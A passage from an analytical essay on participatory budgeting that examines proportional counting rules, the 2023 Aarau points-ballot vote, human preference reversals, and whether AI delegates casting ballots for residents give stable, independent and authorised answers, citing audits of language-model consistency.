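Skowron and colleagues define a property called proportional representation, under which a group of at least *ℓn/L* voters is entitled to an amount *ℓ* of the budget. If all its members give points to every project in a set that costs no more than *ℓ*, and to no other project, the rule must fund the whole set. For instance, with *n* = 100 voters and a budget of *L* = $100,000, 40 voters who agree on $40,000 worth of projects must get all of them. The elimination rule has this property, but greedy rules don't. Sorting by points relative to cost does have a weaker property, under which a group can always secure such projects if its members coordinate their ballots in the right way.

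Real ballots will seldom meet these conditions exactly. A voter who gives a single point to a project outside the set is excluded from the group. Even the forty voters in Skowron and colleagues' example don't qualify, because their ten projects cost $100,000 and they are entitled to only $40,000. The elimination rule funds four of their projects, but this property doesn't require it to.

A stronger version covers them by letting a group agree on more projects than it can afford. The rule must then keep funding projects from the group's list as long as another one fits within the group's entitlement. The elimination rule can fail this test. Suppose two voters share $10,000. One puts nearly all her points on a $7,000 project and the rest on a $5,000 one, while the other puts all his on a $6,000 project. The rule eliminates the $5,000 project first because it has hardly any points, and the $6,000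 project eventually wins, even though the $5,000 project is the only one that either voter could pay for with half the budget.

To avoid this, Skowron and colleagues recommend a variant called Minimal Transfers over Costs. When no project is eligible, the rule looks for one that its supporters could fund with all their remaining money, and moves just enough of that money to the project. In the example, the first voter would get the $5,000 project.

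Both versions of the promise protect groups of voters, but not the strength of their preferences. Any number of points above zero has the same effect, so nine points for the ramps and one for the playground count the same as five for each.

Equal shares comes with a similar guarantee, described in *Mathematical guarantees* on the same website as the guide. If the voters who support only one particular project have shares that add up to its cost, that project must win. They can't spend their money on anything else, so they can still afford the project whenever the count gets to it. With the standard greedy method, even a project costing 1 percent of the budget may need the votes of more than 30 percent of voters.

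Rey and Maly also list a guarantee for equal shares that takes strength of preference into account, called extended justified representation up to one project. Suppose a group's shares could pay for a set of projects, and every member gives each project at least a certain number of points. At least one member must then get funded projects worth the sum of those minimum points, or fall short by no more than one project. The guarantee is weak because it covers only one member, who needn't be the one with the most at stake. For approval ballots, equal shares satisfies the full version, which has no one-project allowance. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes equal shares as the only known rule that does so and is fast to compute.

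### Gaining by concentrating points

Proportional rules still give voters reasons to misstate their preferences. Suppose ten residents have $10,000 to spend on a playground, a garden and a mural, which cost $5,000 each. These are their honest ballots:

| | Playground | Garden | Mural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 garden fans, each | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 mural fans, each | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Total points | 55 | 25 | 20 |

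A greedy count funds the playground and the garden. But if one mural fan puts all ten points on the mural, the totals become 49 for the playground, 25 for the garden and 26 for the mural, so the mural beats the garden. The playground still wins, so this voter gets both projects they like. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) calls this free-riding, which means that a voter withholds support from an option that will win without it and may gain influence over other decisions.

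The tactic also works under both proportional rules. With equal shares, the free-rider hasn't paid for the playground, so if the city raises everyone's share step by step, the mural's supporters can afford the mural before the garden's supporters can afford the garden. In the transfer count, the playground now starts $100 short, so the rule eliminates the garden, which has the least support. The garden fans' money then moves to the playground and covers its full cost, which frees the other mural fans' money for the mural.

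Free-riding is risky, however. If all ten residents try it, the mural and the garden each get $5,000 and the playground gets nothing, even though everyone wanted to give the playground at least half of their points.

Transfers do reduce some other incentives to vote strategically. Under a greedy rule, voters waste any points they give to a project that loses or that would have won with fewer, so they do better if they guess which projects are close to winning and concentrate on those. With transfers, a voter can back a favourite that is unlikely to win and still influence the rest of the count, provided they also gave points to something else. They also get back part of what they put on a project that collects more than its cost. In the honest count, the playground collects $5,500, so each mural fan gets back $55 of the $600 they put on it. If it had collected twice its cost, they would have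 got back half.

Under a proportional rule, the road supporters in the neighbourhood can no longer win by putting all ten points on the road, because it costs $100,000 and would have only $51,000 in support. The transfer rule funds the playground and the ramps instead. Equal shares does the same if the city raises the shares and then spends the remainder greedily.

Rey and Maly cite a theorem by Peters that even a very weak form of proportionality is incompatible with strategy-proofness, so no proportional rule can guarantee that voters never gain by misstating their preferences. To gain this way, a voter needs a good idea of how others will vote. Few residents have one, but a company whose AI delegates fill in thousands of ballots might.

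### The 2023 vote in Aarau

Aarau combined its ten-point ballot with equal shares in June 2023. People had submitted 161 ideas for spending CHF 50,000, and 33 of them reached the ballot. Voters had to give points to at least three projects, which limited how far they could concentrate their points. According to Pournaras (2025), the main study of the vote, 1,703 people voted, 1,330 of them from Aarau. The city raised the shares step by step to use up the budget, and 17 projects won. The requested costs listed for each winner in *Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), add up to CHF 49,400.

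Pournaras finds that a standard greedy count of the same ballots would have funded only seven projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a summary on the equal shares website, all seven would have been city-wide or in the central district, while equal shares funded projects in every district.

The main loser was "Wild bees' paradise", which came third in popularity but would have taken 40 percent of the budget. Equal shares didn't fund it. Before the city raised the shares, each voter had about CHF 29, so paying for the project would have taken the full shares of about 680 voters. The most expensive winner, a series of summer film nights at the swimming pool, cost CHF 10,000, and more than half of the winners cost CHF 2,300 or less.

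This pattern is common. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) compares the two rules on 811 real elections and finds that equal shares tends to select more projects but less popular ones. More voters get something they supported, though some may have preferred one large project to several small ones.

The comparison with a greedy count has limits. It applies both rules to the same ballots, but people might have voted differently if they had expected a greedy count, and proposers might have asked for different amounts, since the city had told both groups that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. The comparison also measures only the effect of the counting rule, so it can't show whether Aarau would have got the same 17 winners from simple ticks. Pournaras's team helped design the process, which is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere too.

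Turnout was also small, below the 5,000 voters the city had hoped for, and about a fifth of those who took part lived outside Aarau. City staff found the method hard to explain. Survey respondents were mildly positive about using it again, with an average answer of 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10. Counting winners also overstates what residents received. By the end of 2024, nine projects were complete, five had been given more time and three had failed, including a plan for public bicycle pumps that the city now intends to carry out itself.

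### How much of the ballot reaches the outcome

Larger recounts suggest that some of the benefit of proportional rules comes from taking cost into account. Skowron and colleagues recounted Warsaw's 2019 city-wide vote, in which 86,721 people could each approve up to ten of 101 projects. Under the city's greedy rule, 5.1 percent of voters got none of the projects they had supported. Minimal Transfers over Costs reduced this to 2.7 percent, but so did a greedy rule that ranks projects by support relative to cost.

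Transfers made more difference in simulations of an invented city where 40 percent of people live in the suburbs. A greedy rule gave the suburbs 11 percent of the spending when it sorted projects by points and 15 percent when it sorted them by points relative to cost. Minimal Transfers over Costs gave them 23 percent, and another transfer rule gave them 32 percent, the most of any rule tested. Both transfer rules have the stronger proportionality property, but the suburbs' share of spending was still well below their share of the population.

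Premise 2, that a suitable counting rule carries the information on expressive ballots into the outcome, therefore holds only in part. Proportional rules do much better than greedy ones at giving a minority some of what it asked for, because of their guarantees. They do this by making large projects, including popular ones, harder to fund, and they don't stop tactical voting.

There is less evidence that strength of preference affects the outcome. Points decide where a voter's money starts under the transfer rule and how supporters divide a project's cost under equal shares. But most of the guarantees would be the same if voters had only ticked projects, as Warsaw's voters did. *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World* reports an experiment in which the ballot format strongly affected the results of greedy counts but not those of equal shares, so a city that adopts equal shares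 may gain less from the extra detail of a points ballot. Recounting Aarau's ballots with every positive score turned into a tick would show how many of the 17 winning projects won because of the points.

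## What a ballot requires of the preference behind it

A counting rule gives the same result for the same ballots, whether residents spent an hour weighing their points or a computer generated them at random. To call that result the residents' choice, a city has to assume that each ballot is stable, independent of other ballots and authorised by the voter (a "stable private input"). Premise 3 is that human voters meet these conditions well enough, but testing AI delegates requires more exact definitions.

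### Stability, independence and authority

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a standard assumption of economic theory, that a preference should not depend on how the options are described or how the preference is elicited. This assumption can define stability. A ballot is stable if any two versions of the question that offer the same options and information lead to answers that imply the same preferences. The order of projects on the page should not affect those preferences, and neither should the number of times someone runs a program. If a voter moves points after reading a corrected cost estimate, that doesn't make the ballot unstable, because the voter has new information.

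Two ballots are independent if no common source explains the similarities that remain after accounting for what each voter wants and why. Two wheelchair users who both give nine points to the ramps can have independent ballots, but not if an app enters nine points for everyone who mentions a wheelchair. One way to check is to imagine changing the app but not the voters, and count how many ballots would change.

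Authority means that the person can own, change and answer for the ballot. They own it if they have agreed to let it count as theirs, with a fair idea of what it contains or how the delegate will fill it in. They must be able to change or withdraw it until the count. They answer for it if they are responsible for it and could give their reasons if they wanted to, though they don't have to defend it in public, since most votes are secret.

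A ballot can meet some of these conditions without the others. A resident who copies her brother's ballot every year has authority over her own, but the two ballots aren't independent. A resident who votes by tossing a coin has authority over his ballot, and it is independent, but it isn't stable.

### A delegate that returns three different ballots

Suppose a delegate has interviewed someone who wants the playground, and its developer runs it three times on the same interview. It divides the ten points between the playground and the ramps as 8 and 2, then 7 and 3, then 9 and 1. Strictly speaking, the ballot is unstable, since neither the person nor the projects changed between runs. But all three runs put the playground far ahead, and their average is a reasonable ballot.

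Now suppose the runs give 8 and 2, then 2 and 8, then 5 and 5. The average is again a valid ballot, five points each, but there is no reason to think the person likes the two projects equally. The interview probably didn't establish how the person compares them, so the delegate divided the points at random. The vote would then be random if the delegate submitted the first ballot it produced, or the developer's choice if the developer picked one of the three.

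People's answers also vary between attempts. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had students put prices on bets and choose between them. They later interviewed one student who had priced a bet at 500, 650 and 550 points on three attempts, and another bet at 400 each time. When he had to choose between the two, all three times he chose the bet he had priced lower.

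His prices varied a little from one attempt to the next, but his order of preference reversed when he chose between the options instead of pricing them. Running a delegate three times on the same form would reveal only the variation between attempts. Averaging the runs would reduce that variation but would not remove the form's effect on the answer.

### A thousand voters and one model

When a thousand voters use the same model, the independence of their ballots depends on how much of each ballot the model supplies. If every voter dictates where their points go, the model doesn't affect the vote. But if each voter decides only seven of their ten points and the model puts the other three on tree planting by default, the model allocates 3,000 points, as many as 300 residents have in total.

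The harm depends on what the vote is for. Some votes have a right answer, such as which of two junctions is more dangerous, and independence makes a large vote of this kind reliable. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and these chances are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is practically never wrong, but if all of them repeat the answer of a single source that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 percent of the time.

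Most budget votes are about what people want, so there may be no right answer. If so, a shared source such as an AI model's default is a problem of fairness, because it gains influence that the city meant to divide equally among residents. Human voters also share sources, such as a newspaper that endorses a project. But a resident can read an endorsement and disagree with it, which she can't do with a default she doesn't know about.

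### An accurate forecast that nobody authorised

If a company predicted a resident's ballot from her purchases and movements, got every point right, and submitted it without asking her, the count would be the same as if she had voted.

Turnout in participatory budgeting is usually low, so an accurate forecast for most residents would be that they won't vote. A company that fills in their ballots anyway is predicting how they would vote if they took part, which they may have chosen not to do.

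Even if this resident would have voted, the forecast takes a decision away from her. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this argument against replacing votes with AI-inferred preferences. Voters decide how to turn their preferences into numbers, whereas an AI system assigns the numbers by a process that people can hardly interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* raises a related objection to digital twins, models that imitate particular people. Once a developer has built a twin from personal data or a single survey, the person has no further say in how it represents them.

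A short story in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) shows why it matters that the voter has a further say. Sylvia has a "voting avatar" that only she may communicate with. She finds that it plans to vote against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies because she had looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity. The avatar's data are correct, but it has wrongly inferred her views from what she read. On another issue, it warns her that her vote clashes with positions she took months earlier, and she ignores the warning. An outside observer couldn't tell whether she had changed her mind or the forecast was mistaken, but Sylvia can.

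### Following instructions and using judgment

Sylvia's avatar has her permission to vote, but that permission can be narrow or broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a long dispute over whether representatives should follow their constituents' expressed preferences or their own understanding of what is best. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in 1967 that neither extreme amounts to representation. In a passage quoted in *Modes of Political Representation* (Andeweg and Thomassen, 2005), she requires the representative to act independently, yet "the represented must be in some sense acting through him". When representatives go against people's wishes, she would judge them by the reasons they give.

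A user might tell a delegate to give nine points to the ramps and one to the playground on a budget ballot. The delegate only has to enter those numbers, and the user can easily check them. But users will more often say something like "I can't get to the shops". If a user says this, the delegate has to judge whether lowering the kerbs two streets away would help her more than the ramps. It also has to judge every project she didn't mention, since leaving one at zero affects the count too.

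Using judgment can also mean choosing differently than the person would have. Suppose she always gives her points to the first few projects on the list because the rest bore her. A forecast with perfect fidelity would reproduce that ballot. On Pitkin's account, a good representative might read the whole list for her, as long as it told her it had done so and could explain its choices.

How fully people need to have worked out their preferences beforehand depends on the arrangement. Andeweg and Thomassen distinguish four arrangements and state what each assumes about voters' preferences. The last column applies them to AI delegates.

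| How people control the representative | What this assumes about their preferences | An AI delegate of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| They give instructions in advance | They formed them beforehand, and they are stable | Enters the points its user dictates |
| They judge afterwards how well it followed their wishes | They formed them beforehand, but may change them | Follows the user's changing views, or loses the job |
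| They choose between programmes in advance | They may form them in response to the programmes | Offers three finished ballots to choose from |
| They judge afterwards what it did on its own initiative | Nothing | Votes on its own judgment and reports back |

Of the four arrangements for an AI delegate, only taking instructions assumes stable preferences, though it looks like the safest. Voters seem to want something close to this from politicians. In a 2003 survey that Andeweg and Thomassen report, 76 percent of Dutch voters thought it more important for politicians to translate citizens' views accurately into policy than to seek support for their own party's views.

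### Human preferences also change with the question

The most serious objection to judging AI delegates by these conditions is that people fail the first one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of bets. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Here is one of the pairs:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
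|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Someone who prefers the safe bet to the long shot should ask more for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, so a larger prize leads to a higher price. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, and the odds matter more to them.

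Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 of the students never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, because students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. After choosing the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent in the first experiment.

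Slovic recounts that the economists Grether and Plott designed experiments to discredit this result and found the reversals anyway. The reversals eventually disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participatory budgeting has little of this, since residents might vote once a year and face no penalty for inconsistent choices.

Similar effects appear in choices about public spending. In a study Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, and 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people choosing between options favour the one that does better on what matters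 most, because that is easy to justify, while filling in a number makes them think about the trade-off.

This complicates the case for expressive ballots. Marking one project is a choice, while dividing points is somewhat closer to filling in a number, so a points ballot may elicit a different preference as well as record more detail. None of these experiments used a points ballot, but a third of the Zurich students contradicted their own ranking when they divided points minutes later.

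Slovic concludes that when options are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, people often construct their preferences while they answer. If voters have no preference until they fill in the ballot, there is no single ballot for a delegate to match.

The experiments probably overstate how often this happens. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets that were worth almost the same, which makes it easy to change which one people prefer. Ana, who can't reach the shops without the ramps, is unlikely to switch to the road just because the city has redesigned its form. The form could easily matter to a voter who has less at stake or has to compare 30 unfamiliar projects. And since the students felt just as strongly about the preferences they reversed, asking voters how sure they are may not identify the answers that a different form would change.

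### Deliberation is meant to change minds

Democratic discussion is meant to change some preferences. List quotes the political theorist Jon Elster's summary of the idea that politics should change preferences "by public debate and confrontation" instead of just adding them up. Dryzek and List (2003) argue in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* that such changes can make voting work better.

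The argument starts from a puzzle that Condorcet found. Suppose a third of the neighbourhood ranks the projects road, playground, ramps; another third ranks them playground, ramps, road; and the last third ranks them ramps, road, playground. Two thirds then prefer the road to the playground, two thirds the playground to the ramps, and two thirds the ramps to the road, so whichever project the city builds, a majority would have preferred another particular project.

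Discussion could help even if residents still disagree. They might come to see the projects on a scale from serving drivers to serving people on foot, with the road at one end, the ramps at the other and the playground in between. People who most want the ramps would then put the road last, and the playground would beat each of the others by two to one. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, because each person has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it.

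Deliberative Polls provide some evidence for this. Researchers interview 130 to 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing materials and a weekend of discussion, and then repeat the questions. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, found that preferences came closer to being single-peaked, even though agreement on the issues did not generally increase. The effect was larger on issues that the public cared less about, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. But participants copying opinion leaders could produce the same pattern, as List notes, so discussion can make voters less independent as well as better informed.

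A delegate that interviewed someone on Friday could predict their Friday ballot perfectly and still misrepresent them after a weekend of discussion. A stable preference can therefore change for a reason, such as new information or a neighbour's argument, but it must not depend on whether the form asks for a choice or a number. These two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in practice, because a new way of describing the options can also give people a new reason.

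### The voter as author

One could argue that a preference formed while filling in a ballot still counts for human voters, because they formed it themselves and have to live with the result. The first reason is convincing. If a resident works out that she wants the ramps more than the playground, that conclusion is hers, even if she had no opinion an hour earlier. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of environmental-value surveys should work like architects, who help build a defensible view, rather than archaeologists, who uncover an existing one.

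But the designer is then partly responsible for the preferences people construct. If a change of task can change support for a programme from 67 percent to 4 percent, the officials who choose the task have more influence than any single voter. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, saw the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient helps construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously, without dominating them. An AI delegate that interviews its user is in much the same position.

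The second half of the defence, that voters live with the result, is weaker. A resident who lets a delegate vote for her also lives with the result, whether or not the city builds the ramps. This gives her a reason to want the vote cast carefully, but it doesn't make a ballot she has never seen her own work. In addition, about a fifth of the voters in Aarau lived outside the town, so the result may have affected them less.

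A ballot that a voter writes herself is legitimate even if it is unstable, because it records her decision. The same is true of an AI draft that she reads and reworks, since she is then constructing her preference with help. But a ballot that an AI delegate writes alone doesn't have this legitimacy. If it is unstable and she never saw it, the city learns little about her from it, and it doesn't record a decision she made.

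### Judging a delegate by the outcome

If people have no fixed ballot to copy, an alternative is to judge delegates by results. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, call AI agents good representatives if the group reaches outcomes that are just as good for its members as those the people would have reached themselves. They measure the shortfall as

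max<sub>*τ*, *Q*</sub> *D*( E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*\*, *τ*], E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π̃*, *τ*] ).

Here *π*\* is how the people behave, *π̃* is how the group behaves once agents replace some or all of them, and *τ* is the decision procedure, which in a vote is the counting rule. *Q*(*ω*) lists how good the outcome *ω* is for each participant, E averages over chance, and *D* measures the difference. The formula takes the largest difference over a chosen set of procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, so a perfect representative scores zero.

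Jarrett and colleagues don't simply require an agent to respond exactly as the person would. They say this would be too strict, because two comments can differ in style and have the same effect. It could also be too lenient, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, and the participants criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. The researchers replaced some of the critiques with ones from language models, and had another model compare the resulting statements with the originals. The weakest stand-in, a small model not trained for the task, fell 13 percent short of the best possible score when it replaced one participant and 30 percent short when it replaced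 everyone. The researchers think a single replacement mattered less because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques.

One bad representative does limited damage in a group of five, and in an electorate it can have no effect on the outcome. Suppose that in the neighbourhood of 100 residents, a delegate for one of those who want the ramps puts all ten points on the road. The totals become 214 for the road, 411 for the playground and 375 for the ramps, so a greedy count still funds the playground and the ramps. Under equal shares, the ramps are $1,000 short at first, but the step that raises everyone's share covers the gap. The outcome is unchanged, so the delegate passes the test even though its ballot is the opposite of what its user wanted. In a vote as large as Aarau's, almost any single ballot would pass.

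The definition can be defended because it takes the worst case over a set of procedures. If the set includes a rule that funds whatever this one resident asks for, every error that matters to her shows up. How strict the definition is therefore depends on which procedures are in the set, and a city that tests delegates only with its own counting rule would learn very little about any one delegate.

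Replacing every voter with a delegate at once would reveal a bias that many delegates share, but it could miss individual failures. Suppose Ana's delegate submits the ballot of a driver who wants the road, and the driver's delegate submits Ana's ballot. Standard counting rules ignore who cast which ballot, so the result stays the same even though both delegates have misrepresented their users.

It is better to compare points ballots directly. They contain only numbers, so the worry about style doesn't apply, and there is no conversation in which small errors could grow. The outcome test is still a useful second check because it shows whether the remaining errors would change what the city builds. Neither test establishes authority. Jarrett and colleagues train their agents to copy people, including their biases, and intend them for simulations, not as substitutes for human accountability.

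### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 holds in a weaker form. A city can be fairly confident that Ana wants the ramps, but not that she wants them exactly nine times as much as the playground, because the form she filled in affects the numbers she gives. Residents are independent enough in that they draw on many sources and can reject any of them, even if discussion brings their views closer together.

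Authority is the condition that human voters meet most fully, and it makes up for some of their instability. A city counts a hesitant or inconsistent ballot in full because the resident chose to cast it. An AI delegate doesn't have that authority unless its user has read and accepted the ballot. Without that approval, being as consistent as the user isn't enough for the delegate to replace them, and it needs better evidence than a human voter does that the points reflect what the user wants.

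## Whether an AI delegate gives the same answer when the question changes form

Premise 4 holds that AI delegates, like human voters, supply preferences that are stable, independent and authorised. Stability is the easiest to test, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in two forms and compare the answers without knowing what the person wants.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on a task similar to a delegate's. The audit gave six language models short descriptions of what someone wanted and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For every model, the answers contradicted each other in ways chance could not explain.

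### Two ways to ask what someone would pay

The descriptions were one or two sentences long. One described a traveller who mainly wanted a short trip and would pay somewhat more for it, but still cared about the price. For each description, the models answered two types of question. In an item query, the model is given a flight without a price and answers with the most the traveller would pay for it. In an offer-pair query, the model is given two flights with their prices and answers with how much the second price would have to change to make the traveller indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second price could rise by that amount, so the second flight is the better deal at the current prices.

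The audit connects the two types of query by assuming that an offer is worth *U(x)* − *p* to the traveller, where *U(x)* is the value of item *x* and *p* is its price. Suppose flight A costs $360 and flight B costs $520, and a model's answers put the most the traveller would pay at $400 for A and $500 for B. Then A would gain the traveller $40 and B would lose them $20. B is $60 worse, so the answer to the offer-pair query should be −$60.

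One consistency test checks this. If the model answers −$30 instead of −$60, its two estimates are $30 apart. If it answers +$10, the two estimates rank the flights in opposite order. The other test uses only offer-pair queries, and compares the model's direct answer about two flights with the sum of its answers through a third. If the model says that flight C is $10 worse than A, and that B is $50 worse than C, then its direct answer should be that B is $60 worse than A.

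The researchers also tested the answers jointly. For each description, they looked for the set of values that came closest to reproducing all the model's average answers, and measured the remaining error. Each item could take any value, so a model couldn't fail just because it weighed travel time or floor space in an unusual way.

Each model answered 300 questions, 15 times per question. Every question went into a fresh prompt, so the model could not see its earlier answers and make the new ones match.

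All six models failed the joint test, five of them for all nine descriptions and Qwen 3.6 27B for four. The table shows how often answers to the two types of question differed by more than chance would explain, and how often they clearly favoured different offers. It also shows the typical error that remained after fitting the best set of values, as a percentage of the average price.

| Model | Question types disagree | Preferred offer reverses | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels |
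|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

Qwen had the largest error for hotels, although it looks like the most consistent model in the first two columns. Its answers varied so much from run to run that the test often couldn't distinguish a real disagreement from chance. For one apartment description, Qwen's error of $67 was not statistically significant, while Claude's error of $28 was.

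The test that adds up steps gave milder results. Between 6.2 and 68.8 percent of comparisons disagreed, depending on the model, and reversals were rare. But smaller steps led to larger errors. In a separate check on four paths, GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8.3 percent of the price with two steps to 36.2 percent with sixteen. A delegate that compared each project on a long list only with the next one could make similar errors.

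### Why more runs don't help

To separate the sources of error, Ford and colleagues split each answer *Y* into three parts:

*Y* = *m*(*U*\*) + *δ* + *ε*

*U*\* is the best-fitting set of values, and *m*(*U*\*) is the answer it implies for this question. The persistent discrepancy *δ* is the gap between that answer and the model's average answer. The noise *ε* is the difference between a single run's answer and the model's average, and it averages zero across runs.

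If the noise has variance *σ*², the average of *n* runs misses *m*(*U*\*) by an expected squared error of *δ*² + *σ*²/*n*. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose single answers typically vary by $15 around an average that is $10 off:

| Runs averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | $18.00 |
| 15 | $10.70 |
| 100 | $10.10 |
| 1,000 | $10.00 |

After 15 runs, the discrepancy accounts for nearly all the remaining error. A developer who repeated a set of a thousand runs would get almost the same answer each time, and might take this as proof that the delegate is reliable. They would discover the discrepancy only by asking a different type of question.

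The discrepancy measures how far an answer is from the best compromise between all of the model's answers. That compromise could itself be wrong, so a discrepancy does not necessarily mean that the answer is wrong about the person.

### What this could do to a ten-point ballot

The audit did not include points ballots, so the following example only illustrates how the same problem could affect one. The numbers are invented.

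An AI delegate has to divide ten points among the ramps, the playground and the road for a resident it has interviewed. Its developer first has it estimate the most she would pay in extra tax for each project. It estimates $60 for the ramps, $30 for the playground and $10 for the road, and divides the points in proportion, giving them six, three and one.

The developer then asks about trade-offs between pairs of projects. The delegate now says that the playground is worth $40 more to her than the road and $10 more than the ramps. When asked to compare the ramps and the road directly, it says the ramps are worth $50 more. Trade-offs give only differences in value, so the developer keeps the $10 for the road as a starting value.

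| Method | Ramps | Playground | Road | Points, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value each project separately | $60 | $30 | $10 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Compare the playground with the road, then the ramps with the playground | $40 | $50 | $10 | 4, 5, 1 |
| Compare the ramps and the playground with the road | $60 | $50 | $10 | 5, 4, 1 |

All three ballots come from the same interview and the same model, but they don't all have the same project as her favourite. If the starting value were $100 instead of $10, the second method would spread the points almost evenly, because a gap of $40 is small compared with $100.

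A developer could avoid contradictions between ballots by always using one method. But that choice would still affect how many points each project received, and the resident would probably never be told about it.

The second row is an extreme case. Only 19 of the audit's 288 comparisons between question types, or about 7 percent, clearly reversed the preferred offer, while 73 percent showed a disagreement about amounts. This gap is partly due to the stricter criterion for a reversal, but the hotel results suggest that the answers were also more consistent about order than about amount. In half of the hotel comparisons, answers to the two question types differed by at least a quarter of the average price, even after allowing for chance, compared with 4 percent of the flight and apartment comparisons. Yet hotels produced just one of the 19 reversals. The rooms ranged from half a star to five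 stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so it was probably often clear which offer was better, even when the models' answers differed on how much better.

Ford and colleagues point out that the comparison between hotels and the other two domains is not controlled. The hotel questions covered only three rooms, so the joint test had fewer values it could adjust to fit contradictory answers. But if the pattern holds for ballots, a delegate's order of clear favourites is more reliable than the number of points it gives them. That would weaken the case for points ballots in particular, because they add information about strength of preference that a ranking lacks.

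### Formats other than prices

Decisions, like numerical answers, can change with the form of the question. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked ten models whether an AI agent should carry out an action for a user or check first. The models judged the same 48 cases in five equivalent formats, including a menu of options, the same menu in a different order, and an open question. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

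Claude Opus 4.8 also had the most reversals in the pricing audit, so a model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another. But the models that answered identical questions most consistently tended to shift less between formats. Repeated runs can therefore give a developer some warning that a model's answers may shift with the format, though averaging the runs doesn't remove the shift.

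The length of the answer also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in longer ones. A delegate might therefore argue for one set of priorities in a written opinion but give its points to another.

### Letting the model answer "equal" or "depends"

Some of these shifts may occur because the model has to state a preference it doesn't have. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values should generally take priority. They also gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions that serve different values. They ranked the values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with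 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose one value | Must choose one action | Varies widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose one action | Much higher for many models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

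In the general questions, models chose "equal" or "depends" between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time when those options were available. Without them, models had to pick a winner even when their preference was weak, which made the ranking less clear. Excluding these weak preferences made the ranking a better predictor of what the model did in the dilemmas.

The drop to a near-zero correlation in the last row is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues excluded all neutral answers before ranking the values, which left many models with few choices to base the ranking on. The correlation may therefore be near zero because too few choices remained, not because the models acted against their stated values.

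A points ballot resembles the forced questions because the delegate has to assign the points unless the city accepts an answer like "depends". If a delegate gives the playground four points and the ramps three, nobody can tell whether it found a slight preference in the interview or just had to fill in the ballot.

The same researchers tried to make the models more consistent by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. This matters for delegates because they often work from a written list of priorities. Shorter lists may work better. In earlier work the researchers cite, similar instructions improved the match by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six.

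### Several rankings in one model

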